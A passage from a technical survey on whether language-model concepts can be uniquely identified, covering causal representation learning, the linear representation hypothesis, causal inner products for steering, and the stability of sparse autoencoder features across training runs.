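The matrices B_τ describe influences from earlier tokens, M describes influences between concepts at the same token, and ε_t is independent noise. The theorem requires a smooth, positive density and enough variation in how past concepts affect later ones. Links must also be sparse enough that no neighbour of a concept is linked to all of that concept's other neighbours. Under these conditions, a fitted model with the fewest links consistent with the data recovers the concepts up to order and scale. Recovering the causal graph also requires that linked concepts at the same token have different causes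 among earlier tokens.

Because the model is linear, Song and colleagues could train it at a much larger scale than earlier methods. On synthetic data with 128 to 1,024 dimensions, the average correlation between true and recovered concepts stayed around 0.9, whereas an earlier nonlinear method ran out of memory above 200 dimensions. They then trained the model on activations from Pythia-160m, a small language model, over 50 million tokens. In legal texts, it linked a feature for "appeals" to a later feature for "affirmed", which matches how courts report their decisions. The strongest link in legal text had a coefficient 19.95 times the standard deviation of all the coefficients, compared with 0.54 times for a regression on ordinary SAE features.

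The guarantee applies less directly to these results than to the synthetic ones. An invertible linear map requires as many concepts as activation entries. Pythia-160m has 768 entries, but the main examples come from a version with 3,072 features. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that a linear model may miss nonlinear interactions. The links they found are plausible, but there is no list of Pythia's true concepts to compare them with.

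### Recovering only the chosen concepts

Someone who wants to edit five concepts may not care about the thousand others behind the text, so Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, try to recover only a chosen set. They write each observation as x = f(z), where z is a hidden vector of d numbers and f is a differentiable function that never maps two values of z to the same x. The vector z can have any distribution with a density, and its entries need not be the true causes of the data or mean anything individually. A simple concept is a vector w, and its value in a text is w·z. The values of z for which the concept has value b form a flat surface, or affine subspace, defined by w·z = b. A concept with several parts uses a matrix W and the equations Wz = b.

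The data come from selection. Starting with ordinary texts, a collector keeps those that seem to have the desired value, with some error in the judgement. If the error is Gaussian with variance σ², the selected texts have density

p_b(z) ∝ p(z) exp[−(w·z − b)² / (2σ²)]

For example, let t = w·z be formality and σ = 1, and suppose the collector makes one dataset of texts with formality around 1 and another with formality around 3. Subtracting the log density of the first dataset from that of the ordinary texts gives (t − 1)²/2 plus a constant, and doing the same with the second dataset gives (t − 3)²/2 plus a constant. Subtracting the second result from the first leaves 2t plus a constant. The stretching factor of f also cancels, so the analyst can compute formality for any text in the data, up to scale and shift, without knowing f or p.

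Rajendran and colleagues need at least n + 2 datasets, including the ordinary data, to recover n concepts in this way, and that number is typically enough. The concept vectors must be linearly independent, and the datasets must vary enough to distinguish the concepts. Some weighted combination of the log-density differences must also cancel every squared term and leave every linear one. For any two concepts, there must be a dataset selected for the first and not the second. If all red objects are large and all large objects are red, no method can tell the two concepts apart. Four datasets could be enough for politeness and agreement: ordinary texts, texts selected for a level of politeness, texts selected for a level of agreement, and texts selected for different levels of both.

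The analyst does not need to know which concepts each dataset was selected for. The log-density difference for a dataset is smallest on a surface whose dimension is d minus the number of selected concepts, so the analyst can get that number from the surface's dimension. Repeating this for sums of the differences over groups of datasets shows which datasets share a concept. The proof then recovers the selected values, up to the choice of scale and origin, from differences between the minima. Rajendran and colleagues differentiate the resulting equations to show that any two models that fit the data must agree on every chosen concept.

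Recovering every causal variable takes more data because each one needs its own source of variation, as the two-concept example of Squires and colleagues shows. When only the chosen concepts are recovered, p(z) appears in both densities and cancels, along with everything about the unchosen parts of z. The analyst therefore never has to determine those parts, and the theorem holds even if they are distorted. With 1,000 hidden variables and five chosen concepts, this takes seven selected or ordinary datasets instead of about 1,000 interventional ones. Adapting the iVAE proof would take 2n + 1 datasets for n chosen concepts, or 11 in this case, because it treats the squared and linear terms as separate unknowns.

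But identifying only the chosen concepts limits what an editor can do with the result. The theorem shows how to read a concept from z, but not which change to z would alter that concept alone. Suppose z contains formality and length, and only formality is a chosen concept. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 5) to z raises formality by the same amount, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the edit that leaves length unchanged. An editor would have to add every concept that should stay unchanged to the chosen set, with enough datasets to identify each one. And if the people selecting formal texts are also influenced by politeness, the recovered concept will be their mixture of formality and politeness.

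Rajendran and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data with two to four concepts and up to eight hidden variables. Average correlations between learned and true concept values ranged from 0.86 to 0.98. They also examined CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with captions, using held-out images of simple shapes. The values of a learned shape concept clustered around a different level for each shape, and the values from two CLIP models were approximately linearly related. In LLaMA, a language model, replacing a steering vector for truthfulness with a steering matrix improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthful answers, but higher accuracy alone does not show whether other concepts stayed fixed.

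### Predicting combinations that nobody has observed

An editor may also want to know what happens when several conditions change together. Yi and colleagues address this with concept modulation models, in which a condition u determines the distribution of the concepts and the concepts generate the observation. In their main example,

p(c | u) ∝ q(c) exp[g(u)·c]

where g(u) is an unknown vector that describes the effect of the condition. If the differences g(u) − g(u₀) span the whole concept space, the data determine the concepts up to linear mixing and a shift. If they span a smaller space, the data determine only the part of the concepts that lies in it, again up to linear mixing and a shift.

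Predicting an unseen condition requires another assumption, because g could have any value there. Yi and colleagues assume that effects combine in a known way on the log scale. In the simplest case, the attribute potential for "formal and brief" is the potential for "formal" plus the potential for "brief", up to a constant. Two models that agree on ordinary texts, formal texts and brief texts must then agree on texts that are both formal and brief. The theorem also allows interactions. If ten attributes interact at most in pairs, data on 56 combinations (no attributes, each one alone, and every pair) determine the distributions for all 1,024.

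This prediction works even if the concepts remain linearly mixed, because every model that fits the data and satisfies the assumption predicts the same distribution of observations. It fails if the combination has an effect that the assumption excludes. For example, if formality and brevity together make a text sound curt but neither does alone, data on each separately will not reveal this. The guarantee covers texts produced under given conditions, so it extends to edited activations only if the edit changes the concepts in the same way as the condition does.

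### What an editor would have to supply

| Assumption | Guarantee | What someone editing a language model would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts are independent given a label, with dk + 1 varied conditions | Order and a separate rescaling of each concept; only linear mixing if Gaussian means alone change | Many labelled corpora, each with independent concepts |
| Linear causal model and linear mixing, with one perfect intervention per concept | Order and scale | Texts in which each concept in turn varies free of its usual causes |
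| Polynomial mixing, with one do-intervention per concept | Order, scale and shift | Texts that hold each concept in turn at one value while the others vary |
| Independent concepts, with pairs that share a known number of them | Order and a separate rescaling of each concept | Rewrites that leave the shared concepts exactly unchanged |
| Sparse links between concepts over time | Order and a rescaling of each concept | Long sequences of activations, and a reason to expect sparse links |
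| Selection on n chosen concepts, with n + 2 datasets | Values of the chosen concepts, up to order, scale and shift | Texts selected for different values of every target and protected concept |
| Effects of conditions add in a known way | Distributions for unseen combinations | Data on each condition and each allowed interaction |

Data can contradict some of these assumptions. If each intervention in the linear model changes only one concept, it changes the inverse covariance matrix by a matrix of rank at most 2, and Squires and colleagues provide a statistical test based on this and similar implications. An analyst can also check whether a polynomial decoder reconstructs the data, whether the recovered coordinates of an iVAE are independent within each condition, and whether the log-density differences in Rajendran and colleagues' setting have the predicted quadratic form. Passing one of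 these tests does not prove the assumption, because another process could produce the same pattern.

Other assumptions depend on facts that are not in the observations. A sparse fitted model does not show that the true links are sparse, because the training procedure is biased toward sparse solutions. Unlabelled pairs cannot show that a rewrite changed only sentiment, although independent annotators can find some failures by scoring the other concepts. If there is enough data, the analyst can also withhold one combination of conditions, predict its distribution from the rest, and compare the prediction with the actual texts.

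## What does next-token training determine about a model's representations?

Every training example for a language model comes with a kind of label, the token that follows the text. Several of the proofs above used labels to rule out remixed concepts, so next-token training might do some of the same work. Let f(x) be a model's final-layer activation for a text x, with d entries. Each token y in the vocabulary has a learned vector g(y), also with d entries, known as its unembedding. The model turns these vectors into probabilities with the softmax formula,

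P(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, show that GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT have this form. They prove that if two such models with the same d always give the same probabilities, then under a mild condition the activations of one are a linear transformation of the activations of the other.

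### Why equal probabilities imply related activations

The sum is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

log P(y_A | x) − log P(y_B | x) = f(x)·(g(y_A) − g(y_B))

A second model, f′ and g′, that gives the same probabilities must give the same value on the right. Repeating this for d pairs of tokens gives d equations, or Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), where the columns of L and L′ are the differences between unembeddings. If both matrices are invertible, then

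f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ f(x)

and the same matrix works for every text. Roeder and colleagues call this requirement the diversity condition. It takes at least d + 1 tokens, and LLaMA-2 7B, for example, has 32,000 tokens for activations with 4,096 entries. They argue that random starting weights make an exact failure vanishingly unlikely.

Here are two models that agree on a text such as "Long live the".

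| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation f(x) | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |
| g("queen") − g("king") | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| g("roi") − g("king") | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Log odds of "queen" against "king" | 2 | 2 |
| Log odds of "roi" against "king" | 1 | 1 |

Model 2 adds the first entry of the activation to the second, and its unembeddings offset this change, so both models give the same probabilities. The two difference vectors are at right angles in Model 1 and at 135 degrees in Model 2, so the probabilities do not determine the angle between them.

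Roeder and colleagues also trained pairs of networks on finite data. Each pair's activations came closer to being linear transformations of each other with more data, larger networks and longer training. This is statistical identifiability, since it concerns agreement between models, and the theorem does not involve concepts.

### Properties that hold in all equivalent models or in none

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) drops the diversity condition and allows the two models' activations to have different numbers of dimensions. Suppose a model's activations fill three dimensions, but the differences between its unembeddings use only the first two. The third coordinate then never affects a probability, so the model could store anything there, including a curved function of the other two coordinates. The paper proves that two models give the same probabilities exactly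 when matching invertible linear maps relate the parts of their activations and unembeddings that affect the output. The remaining parts can differ in any way, so a probe might find a concept in the third coordinate of one model but not in that of another.

They then ask which linear properties equivalent models share. Take a text s and append a question q, such as "Is the text written in English?" The model represents the question linearly if, in the directions that matter for the answer,

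f(s followed by q) = A_q f(s) + a_q

for every text s, with a fixed matrix A_q and vector a_q. In that case, a linear probe on f(s) alone can reproduce the probabilities that the model would give to "yes" and "no" after reading the question. If one model has this property in the part of its activations that affects the output, every model with the same probabilities has it too. So the property holds in all of them or in none, but the theorem doesn't say which.

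Parallel directions are a more familiar example. Within the part of the space that affects the output, the difference between the unembeddings of "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest" exactly when the log odds for the first pair are a fixed multiple of the log odds for the second after every possible text. The model's probabilities therefore determine whether the differences are parallel in that part of the space. Vectors that are parallel in the whole space need not be parallel in an equivalent model, yet researchers regularly see such parallels in plots of real models. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may hold in practice or that the training algorithm favours some of the equivalent solutions.

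Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) pursue the second idea in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They assume that hidden concepts generate the text, and they attribute linear structure to the softmax objective together with the implicit bias of optimisation, which is its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well.

### Activations as mixtures of log-probabilities

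Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, connect the activations to concepts by assuming that hidden discrete concepts c generate both the text x and the next token y, which are independent once we know c. The concepts may depend on one another in any way. For any combination of concept values c, the rules of probability then give

log P(y | x) = log P(c | x) + log P(y | c) − log P(c | x, y)

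We can average this equation over c with weights P(c | y), and subtract the same average for a reference token y₀. The left side becomes f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). The first term on the right becomes a weighted sum of the values log P(c | x), with weights P(c | y) − P(c | y₀). The second doesn't depend on the text. Under the diversity condition, d such equations determine f(x), and if the third term is small,

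f(x) ≈ A [log P(c | x)] + b

The list in brackets has one entry for every combination of concept values. Each entry is the log of a posterior, the probability of that combination given the text.

The third term becomes small if the text and the next token together almost determine the concepts, and if different tokens imply similar probabilities for them. Liu and colleagues consider the second condition mild because each token reflects only a few concepts. But "king" and "queen" imply opposite values of gender, so that pair would not meet it. The differences in probability between tokens, which have to be small under this condition, are also the weights that make up A.

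The result is weaker than identification up to linear mixing. Thirteen binary concepts have 8,192 combinations, twice the 4,096 entries in a LLaMA-2 7B activation, so inverting A generally cannot recover the whole list. The result still helps explain why steering vectors work. If two texts differ in one binary concept and each makes its value almost certain, their activations differ approximately by a multiple of a fixed direction for that concept.

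Liu and colleagues tested a related prediction on 27 concepts, such as gender and plurality, using pairs of words that differ in one concept. They multiplied the concepts' difference vectors by the weights of linear classifiers trained to detect the same concepts. In LLaMA-2, Pythia and other model families, the product was close to the identity matrix, meaning that each classifier responded mainly to its own concept's direction.

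### Undoing the mixture

*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the formula by also assuming that the text almost determines every concept. The activation is then approximately a linear mixture of log-posteriors for individual concepts, so 13 binary concepts need only 26 entries. The paper's method, ConCA, is meant to recover these entries without labels.

The problem has no unique solution. As with any autoencoder, an invertible remixing of the entries fits the activations equally well if A changes to compensate. If there are more entries than activation coordinates, many solutions would remain even if A were known. ConCA therefore adds a sparsity prior, which favors solutions where only a few concept values are likely for any given text. A sparsity penalty pushes values toward zero, but a log-posterior of zero means a probability of 1, so ConCA applies the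 penalty to an approximate exponential of each entry, where a value near zero means that a concept is absent.

Liu and colleagues cite theorems from sparse dictionary learning that guarantee a unique answer under certain conditions. Those theorems concern mixtures of sparse quantities, but ConCA assumes a mixture of the logarithms of sparse quantities, so the guarantee does not directly apply. A prior under which most values are unlikely also fits binary concepts poorly, because one of a binary concept's two values always has a probability of at least a half.

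On the same 27 concepts, ConCA's features correlated with the estimates of supervised probes at about 0.70 to 0.80 on average, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. When classifiers used the features on 113 datasets with few training examples, ConCA often scored higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. These tests measure how well the features can be read, not whether changing one leaves the other concepts unchanged.

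### Reading a concept and writing it

Even an exact reader of a concept can be a poor tool for editing it. Suppose that two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so that the activation is

z = c₁(1, 0) + c₂(0.6, 0.8)

The vector (1, −0.75) reads c₁, because its dot product is 1 with the first direction and 0 with the second. It recovers c₁ perfectly from every activation, and a linear probe trained on enough varied data would find it. The vector that reads c₂ is (0, 1.25).

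Now suppose a developer adds the reader of c₁ to the activation in order to raise c₁.

| Vector added | Change in c₁ | Change in c₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Reader of concept 1, (1, −0.75) | +1.56 | −0.94 |
| Direction of concept 1, (1, 0) | +1.00 | 0 |

If c₁ were honesty and c₂ politeness, adding the reader would make the model much ruder. To ignore politeness, the reader has to tilt away from the politeness direction, so adding it also lowers c₂. The direction (1, 0) is the right vector to add, but as a probe it would return c₁ + 0.6c₂ instead of c₁. A concept's reader and its direction are the same, up to scale, only when the direction is at right angles to those of all the other concepts.

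Linear identifiability does not solve this problem. Suppose an equivalent model doubles the second coordinate and halves the corresponding entries of its unembeddings. The reader of concept 1 becomes (1, −0.375), and adding it now changes c₂ by −0.23 instead of −0.94. The two models give identical probabilities before the edit, but the same editing procedure has different side effects.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves a general version of this point. If an invertible matrix B transforms the activations, directions transform by B and readers by the inverse transpose of B. The only rule that converts readers into directions consistently under every such B sends every reader to zero, so it is useless. A useful conversion requires an inner product, a way of measuring lengths and angles, and Models 1 and 2 above show that the probabilities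 do not determine one.

### An inner product from the vocabulary

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose an inner product based on meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The choice between English and French and the choice between English and Russian are not separable, because a word can't be French and Russian at once.

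In Park and colleagues' framework, the difference between the unembeddings of "queen" and "king" is a reading vector for gender, because its dot product with the final activation f(x) is the log odds of the two words. A writing vector for gender changes these odds but not the odds for any separable concept, such as "King" against "king". Park and colleagues prove that adding such a vector to f(x) has exactly this effect, at any strength. But finding it directly would require reading vectors for d − 1 other separable concepts, where d is the dimension of f(x), to fix every other dimension.

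Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as any inner product that makes the readers of separable concepts orthogonal, and they prove that it converts each reader into the matching writing vector. In the numerical example, the matrix with rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64) defines such an inner product. Multiplying this matrix by the reader (1, −0.75) gives (1, 0), the direction that changes concept 1 alone.

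To estimate this matrix for a real model, they assume that one concept's value in a random vocabulary word is independent of another's. Knowing that a word is French, for example, barely helps predict whether it refers to a man. This assumption leaves the scale of each concept undetermined, and they fix it by using the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembeddings as their estimate. Computing the covariance over the vocabulary rather than over texts avoids some of the correlations in ordinary writing. But it also limits the method to concepts that pairs of single tokens can express, and no such pair distinguishes sycophantic from genuine agreement.

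Park and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-2 7B with the 27 concepts that Liu and colleagues later used. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction better than random differences did. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, and those that weren't tended to be related, such as different verb forms. Adding the writing vector for gender raised the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing those of "King" against "king". "Queen" became the most likely next word after "Long live the" when the vector was added at a strength of 0.2.

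### Random directions are nearly orthogonal too

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, objects that the orthogonality is largely automatic. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal, because the cosine of the angle between two random vectors in n dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. For Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.02. Using the inverse covariance also brings the unembeddings closer to orthogonal, and would make them exactly orthogonal if the vocabulary were no larger than n.

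Golechha and colleagues took the analysis from a follow-up paper by Park's group and applied it to cases where it should have failed. Words for joy came out nearly orthogonal to words for sadness, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. Categories of random, unrelated objects were also nearly orthogonal, as were concept vectors from random, untrained unembeddings. Near-orthogonality is therefore weak evidence that training has organised the concepts separately. The same baseline applies to the near-identity matrix in Liu and colleagues' test, because unrelated vectors would also produce small off-diagonal entries.

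The objection matters more for interpreting the representations than for editing them. In the final layer, adding gender's writing vector changes the odds for another concept in proportion to the causal inner product of the two, so a small inner product means a small side effect, whatever made it small. But small effects can add up across many protected concepts, and a stronger edit enlarges all of them. The joy example also suggests that an edit along the joy direction would leave sadness unchanged when a user would expect it to fall.

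Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, looked instead at the exceptions to orthogonality. They studied the directions between all 28 pairs of eight languages, four Germanic and four Romance, in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. When two pairs had no language in common, their directions were usually nearly orthogonal, which the researchers acknowledge could follow from the method alone. The remaining overlaps followed known relationships between languages. For instance, the direction from Italian to Portuguese also partly separated French texts from Spanish ones. Random vectors would not produce that pattern, but shared spelling might, and some overlaps did reflect surface conventions such as the capitalization of German nouns.

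Languages from one family also formed the corners of a simplex, a shape such as a triangle or tetrahedron. This is weaker evidence, since Golechha and colleagues found simplices for nonsense categories too. When Marinov and colleagues added language vectors to the activations, the odds of individual words generally moved in the expected direction, but the vectors gave only limited control over the text the models generated.

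### Earlier layers, unequal models and curved concepts

The theorems of Roeder, Marconato, Liu and Park all use the softmax formula, which connects only the final activation to the output. Developers often steer at middle layers, and the remaining layers then transform the activation nonlinearly. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* against using the final-layer results to justify claims about middle layers. Inside an attention step, even the angles between query vectors or between key vectors can be arbitrary. Yao and colleagues note that in standard attention one can transform the query vectors by any invertible matrix and the key vectors by its inverse transpose without changing the model's output.

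The comparison between models also requires exactly equal probabilities, and real models only come close. Marconato and colleagues point out that softmax gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so it can't exactly match a source in which some texts never occur. The proof compares log odds, which can still differ greatly when probabilities are nearly equal. For example, if one model gives two rare tokens probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion, and another model reverses them, no probability differs by more than one in a million, but the log odds between the two tokens change from 6.9 to −6.9.

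Several of the results also depend on networks encoding concepts linearly, and the evidence for this is mixed. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that networks encode all their features as directions, from a weak one, that they encode some of them this way. Evidence supports the weak hypothesis for sentiment, truthfulness, place and date, among other concepts, in particular models and layers. Whether a concept appears to be linearly encoded also depends on how researchers define it. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a network that had learned the board game Othello. The probes were only 62% to 75% accurate at distinguishing black pieces from white, but 99% accurate at distinguishing the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

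The strong version has counterexamples. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. The circle lies in a plane, so it fits a broader version of the hypothesis in which a concept can occupy several dimensions. But the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single steering vector can move every day forward by one. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, Merullo and colleagues found linear representations for relations whose terms often occur together in text, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive.

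## Do sparse autoencoders or single neurons give a unique set of concepts?

If activations are sums of concept directions, a = Ac, an analyst can remix the concepts with any invertible matrix and adjust A to compensate. Sparse autoencoders limit this freedom through the assumption that only a few concepts are active in any one text. Suppose two concepts have directions at right angles, and each is active in 10% of texts, independently of the other. The true description uses an average of 0.2 nonzero entries per text. After a 45-degree rotation, almost every text with an active concept needs both entries, so the average rises to 0.38 and the analyst can reject the rotation as less sparse. If both concepts were active in every text, both descriptions would use two entries per text, and sparsity could not distinguish them.

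Statisticians call this problem dictionary learning. The analyst looks for a dictionary D, whose M columns are unit vectors called atoms, and a code z for each activation x, and tries to minimise

the average of ‖x − Dz‖², with at most k nonzero entries in each z

M is usually larger than the number of dimensions, N. Finding the best code for even one activation is computationally hard, so an SAE trains an encoder to produce the code directly. Many recent SAEs replace the sparsity penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

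In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) treat the SAE as an estimator of D and z. They study its statistical identifiability by asking when two training runs must give nearly the same estimates, up to the order and sign of the atoms.

### When a sparse code is unique

Even a known dictionary can allow several codes for the same activation. Let k = 2 and take four atoms in a plane: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (3, 3) is 3 times the first atom plus 3 times the second, and also 2.24 times the third plus 2.24 times the fourth. If the first two atoms stand for politeness and agreement, one encoder could use those concepts and another could use two blends of them, and both would reconstruct the activation without error. Nelson and colleagues prove that dictionaries with this defect exist for any k of at least 2. If the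 data activate the atoms involved, every continuous encoder for such a dictionary has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different atoms on some inputs.

The standard way to exclude such cases is the restricted isometry property. It requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some δ below 1 and every sufficiently sparse z. Suppose this holds for all vectors with up to 2k nonzero entries, and two codes with k entries each give the same activation. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and D sends it to zero, so by the left inequality the difference must itself be zero. In the example, the difference is (3, 3, −2.24, −2.24), so the property fails. A simpler warning sign is high coherence, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms. The first and third atoms have a cosine of 0.89.

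If D is also unknown, the concepts must occur in varied combinations. Suppose politeness and agreement are always active together. Their activations fill a plane, and many pairs of directions in that plane would describe them equally well. If politeness also occurs with humour, those activations fill a second plane, which meets the first along the politeness direction. Nelson and colleagues therefore require that, for every atom, some pairs of codes have only that atom in common. Locatello, Poole and colleagues needed almost the same condition to identify concepts from pairs of observations. The values within each combination must also vary enough to fill its subspace. When Nelson's team checked their proof in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, they found their original version of this last condition too weak and replaced it.

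Nobody can check the isometry property directly for a dictionary of 4,096 atoms with k = 40, because there are too many combinations of atoms. Nelson and colleagues check it only on combinations made up of the atoms active in either of two observed codes. If two SAEs satisfy this approximate condition and the conditions on variety, and both reconstruct the data well, their dictionaries and codes must nearly match. The remaining difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

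### Where sparsity stops helping

A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions can't guarantee a unique code for every activation if texts express more than about N/2 concepts at a time, where N is the number of dimensions. Any N + 1 vectors in N dimensions are linearly dependent, so some nontrivial combination of N + 1 atoms sums to zero. Moving half of the terms to the other side of the equation gives one activation with two codes of about N/2 entries each.

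SAEs that use the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, can go wrong much earlier. Suppose two concepts at right angles each have the value 1 when active. For a text with one active concept, the penalty is 1 under the true description and 1.41 after a 45-degree rotation. For a text with both, it is 2 under the true description but still 1.41 after the rotation, because one rotated direction lies along the sum of the two concepts. If each concept is independently active in more than 59% of texts, the rotated description has the lower average penalty.

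If the dictionary has a spare atom, the problem remains even when concepts are sparser. A third atom that represents both concepts together would lower the penalty on every text where they co-occur, however rare such texts are. The objective favours the true concepts most clearly when each text expresses about one concept, but ordinary texts express several.

### Two seeds, two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160m. They used the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They then paired the features one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity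 of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Even across nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another SAE responded to fragments of longer, often non-English words. A single training run can therefore miss many features that a researcher would find meaningful.

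However, a plausible description of a feature does not show that the feature reflects something the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) notes that SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which standard statistical methods found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

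Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries overlapped less between seeds when they were larger or their codes had more active entries, and overlapped more after longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the many local optima of the training objective. If they are right, the uniqueness theorems could be correct and still give little assurance that two runs will learn the same concepts, because the theorems describe solutions that fit the data well enough, and training may not reach one.

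### An autoencoder built for stability

Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK SAE to allow negative entries, so that one atom can represent both a concept and its opposite. They added a penalty that pushes the atoms active together towards the isometry condition, and replaced the single-step encoder with one that refines its code over five steps. The table gives results for synthetic activations generated from 4,096 known atoms and for Pythia-160m. Dictionary similarity is the average cosine between matched atoms from two runs. Code overlap is the number of entries active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

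| Data and model | Reconstruction error | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Synthetic, all three changes | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia, TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Pythia, negative entries | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Pythia, negative entries and isometry penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Pythia, all three changes | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

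On synthetic data, the full set of changes made the runs almost identical. On Pythia, allowing negative entries raised the overlap from roughly 23 to 31 of the 40 active entries but made reconstruction slightly worse. The five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction but lost the gain in stability. No version beat the ordinary TopK SAE on both stability and reconstruction, either on Pythia or on activations from an image model.

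The isometry penalty did help, as the theory predicts, when a separate algorithm computed the codes from the learned dictionaries. It raised overlap on Pythia from 0.40 to 0.47, although the dictionaries themselves matched slightly less well. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation causes most of the remaining instability, but they say their SAEs may also have been too small to represent the activations adequately.

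### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the concepts and reach a more optimistic conclusion. They assume that a true dictionary of M atoms describes every activation exactly, using at most k positive entries, and that it satisfies the lower half of the isometry property for vectors with up to 2k entries. They also assume that the texts express every combination of k concepts, with enough variation in the concepts' values. They then ask whether a different dictionary could describe the same activations.

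Earlier uniqueness results considered only alternative dictionaries with exactly M atoms and codes of length k. Peng and colleagues prove that no alternative can use shorter codes, and that any alternative with fewer atoms must use codes at least twice as long for some texts. They illustrate the second result with a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for both. The word saves space until the person has to describe a tree alone, which takes two words, the invented one and another that removes the pavement. The theorem does not exclude alternatives with more than M atoms, and nobody knows M for a real model.

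Practical SAEs are smaller than the true dictionary and reconstruct activations imperfectly, so the paper adds what it calls the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. An SAE of size m recovers every atom with

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. The SAE's error must be within a constant factor of the lowest possible for its size, its codes must have the right length, and every atom must sometimes be active without any given other atom. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and the SAE recovers more of the common atoms.

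The guarantee is weak in how many atoms it covers. If an atom's share falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms guaranteed grows only as √m, where m is the SAE's size. For an SAE of size 4,096, √m is 64, which must still be multiplied by an unknown constant. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger proportion of the atoms in simulations.

They tested the theory's predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 entries had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in all five larger SAEs. When they matched features by the texts that activated them, rather than by direction, the figure was 60% for one embedding model and 66% for the other.

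They also trained SAEs of size 16,384 on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched across collections. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, the median share that matched was 1% and the maximum was 15%, so similar data probably don't fully explain the overlap between SAEs.

### Features that split and return

Researchers had often seen a broad feature in a small SAE replaced by several narrow ones in a larger SAE. Peng and colleagues explain this feature splitting by the number of entries available to the SAE, which can change while the true atoms stay fixed. Suppose the true atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat", and every text about a pet concerns a dog or a cat. An SAE with one entry for these atoms learns a blend that is active for all pets. With two entries, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and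 no single feature is active for all pets. With three entries, it can learn all three atoms, so the general feature returns.

They found this pattern for text that begins with the letter "a". In an SAE of size 512, the best feature for "a" was active on 96% of inputs beginning with "ab". At size 2,048 this fell to 24%, because another feature was active on most of those inputs instead, and at size 131,072 it rose back to 95%. The dip disappeared when they gave the small SAEs codes as long as those of the large ones, so overly strict sparsity may cause much of the splitting.

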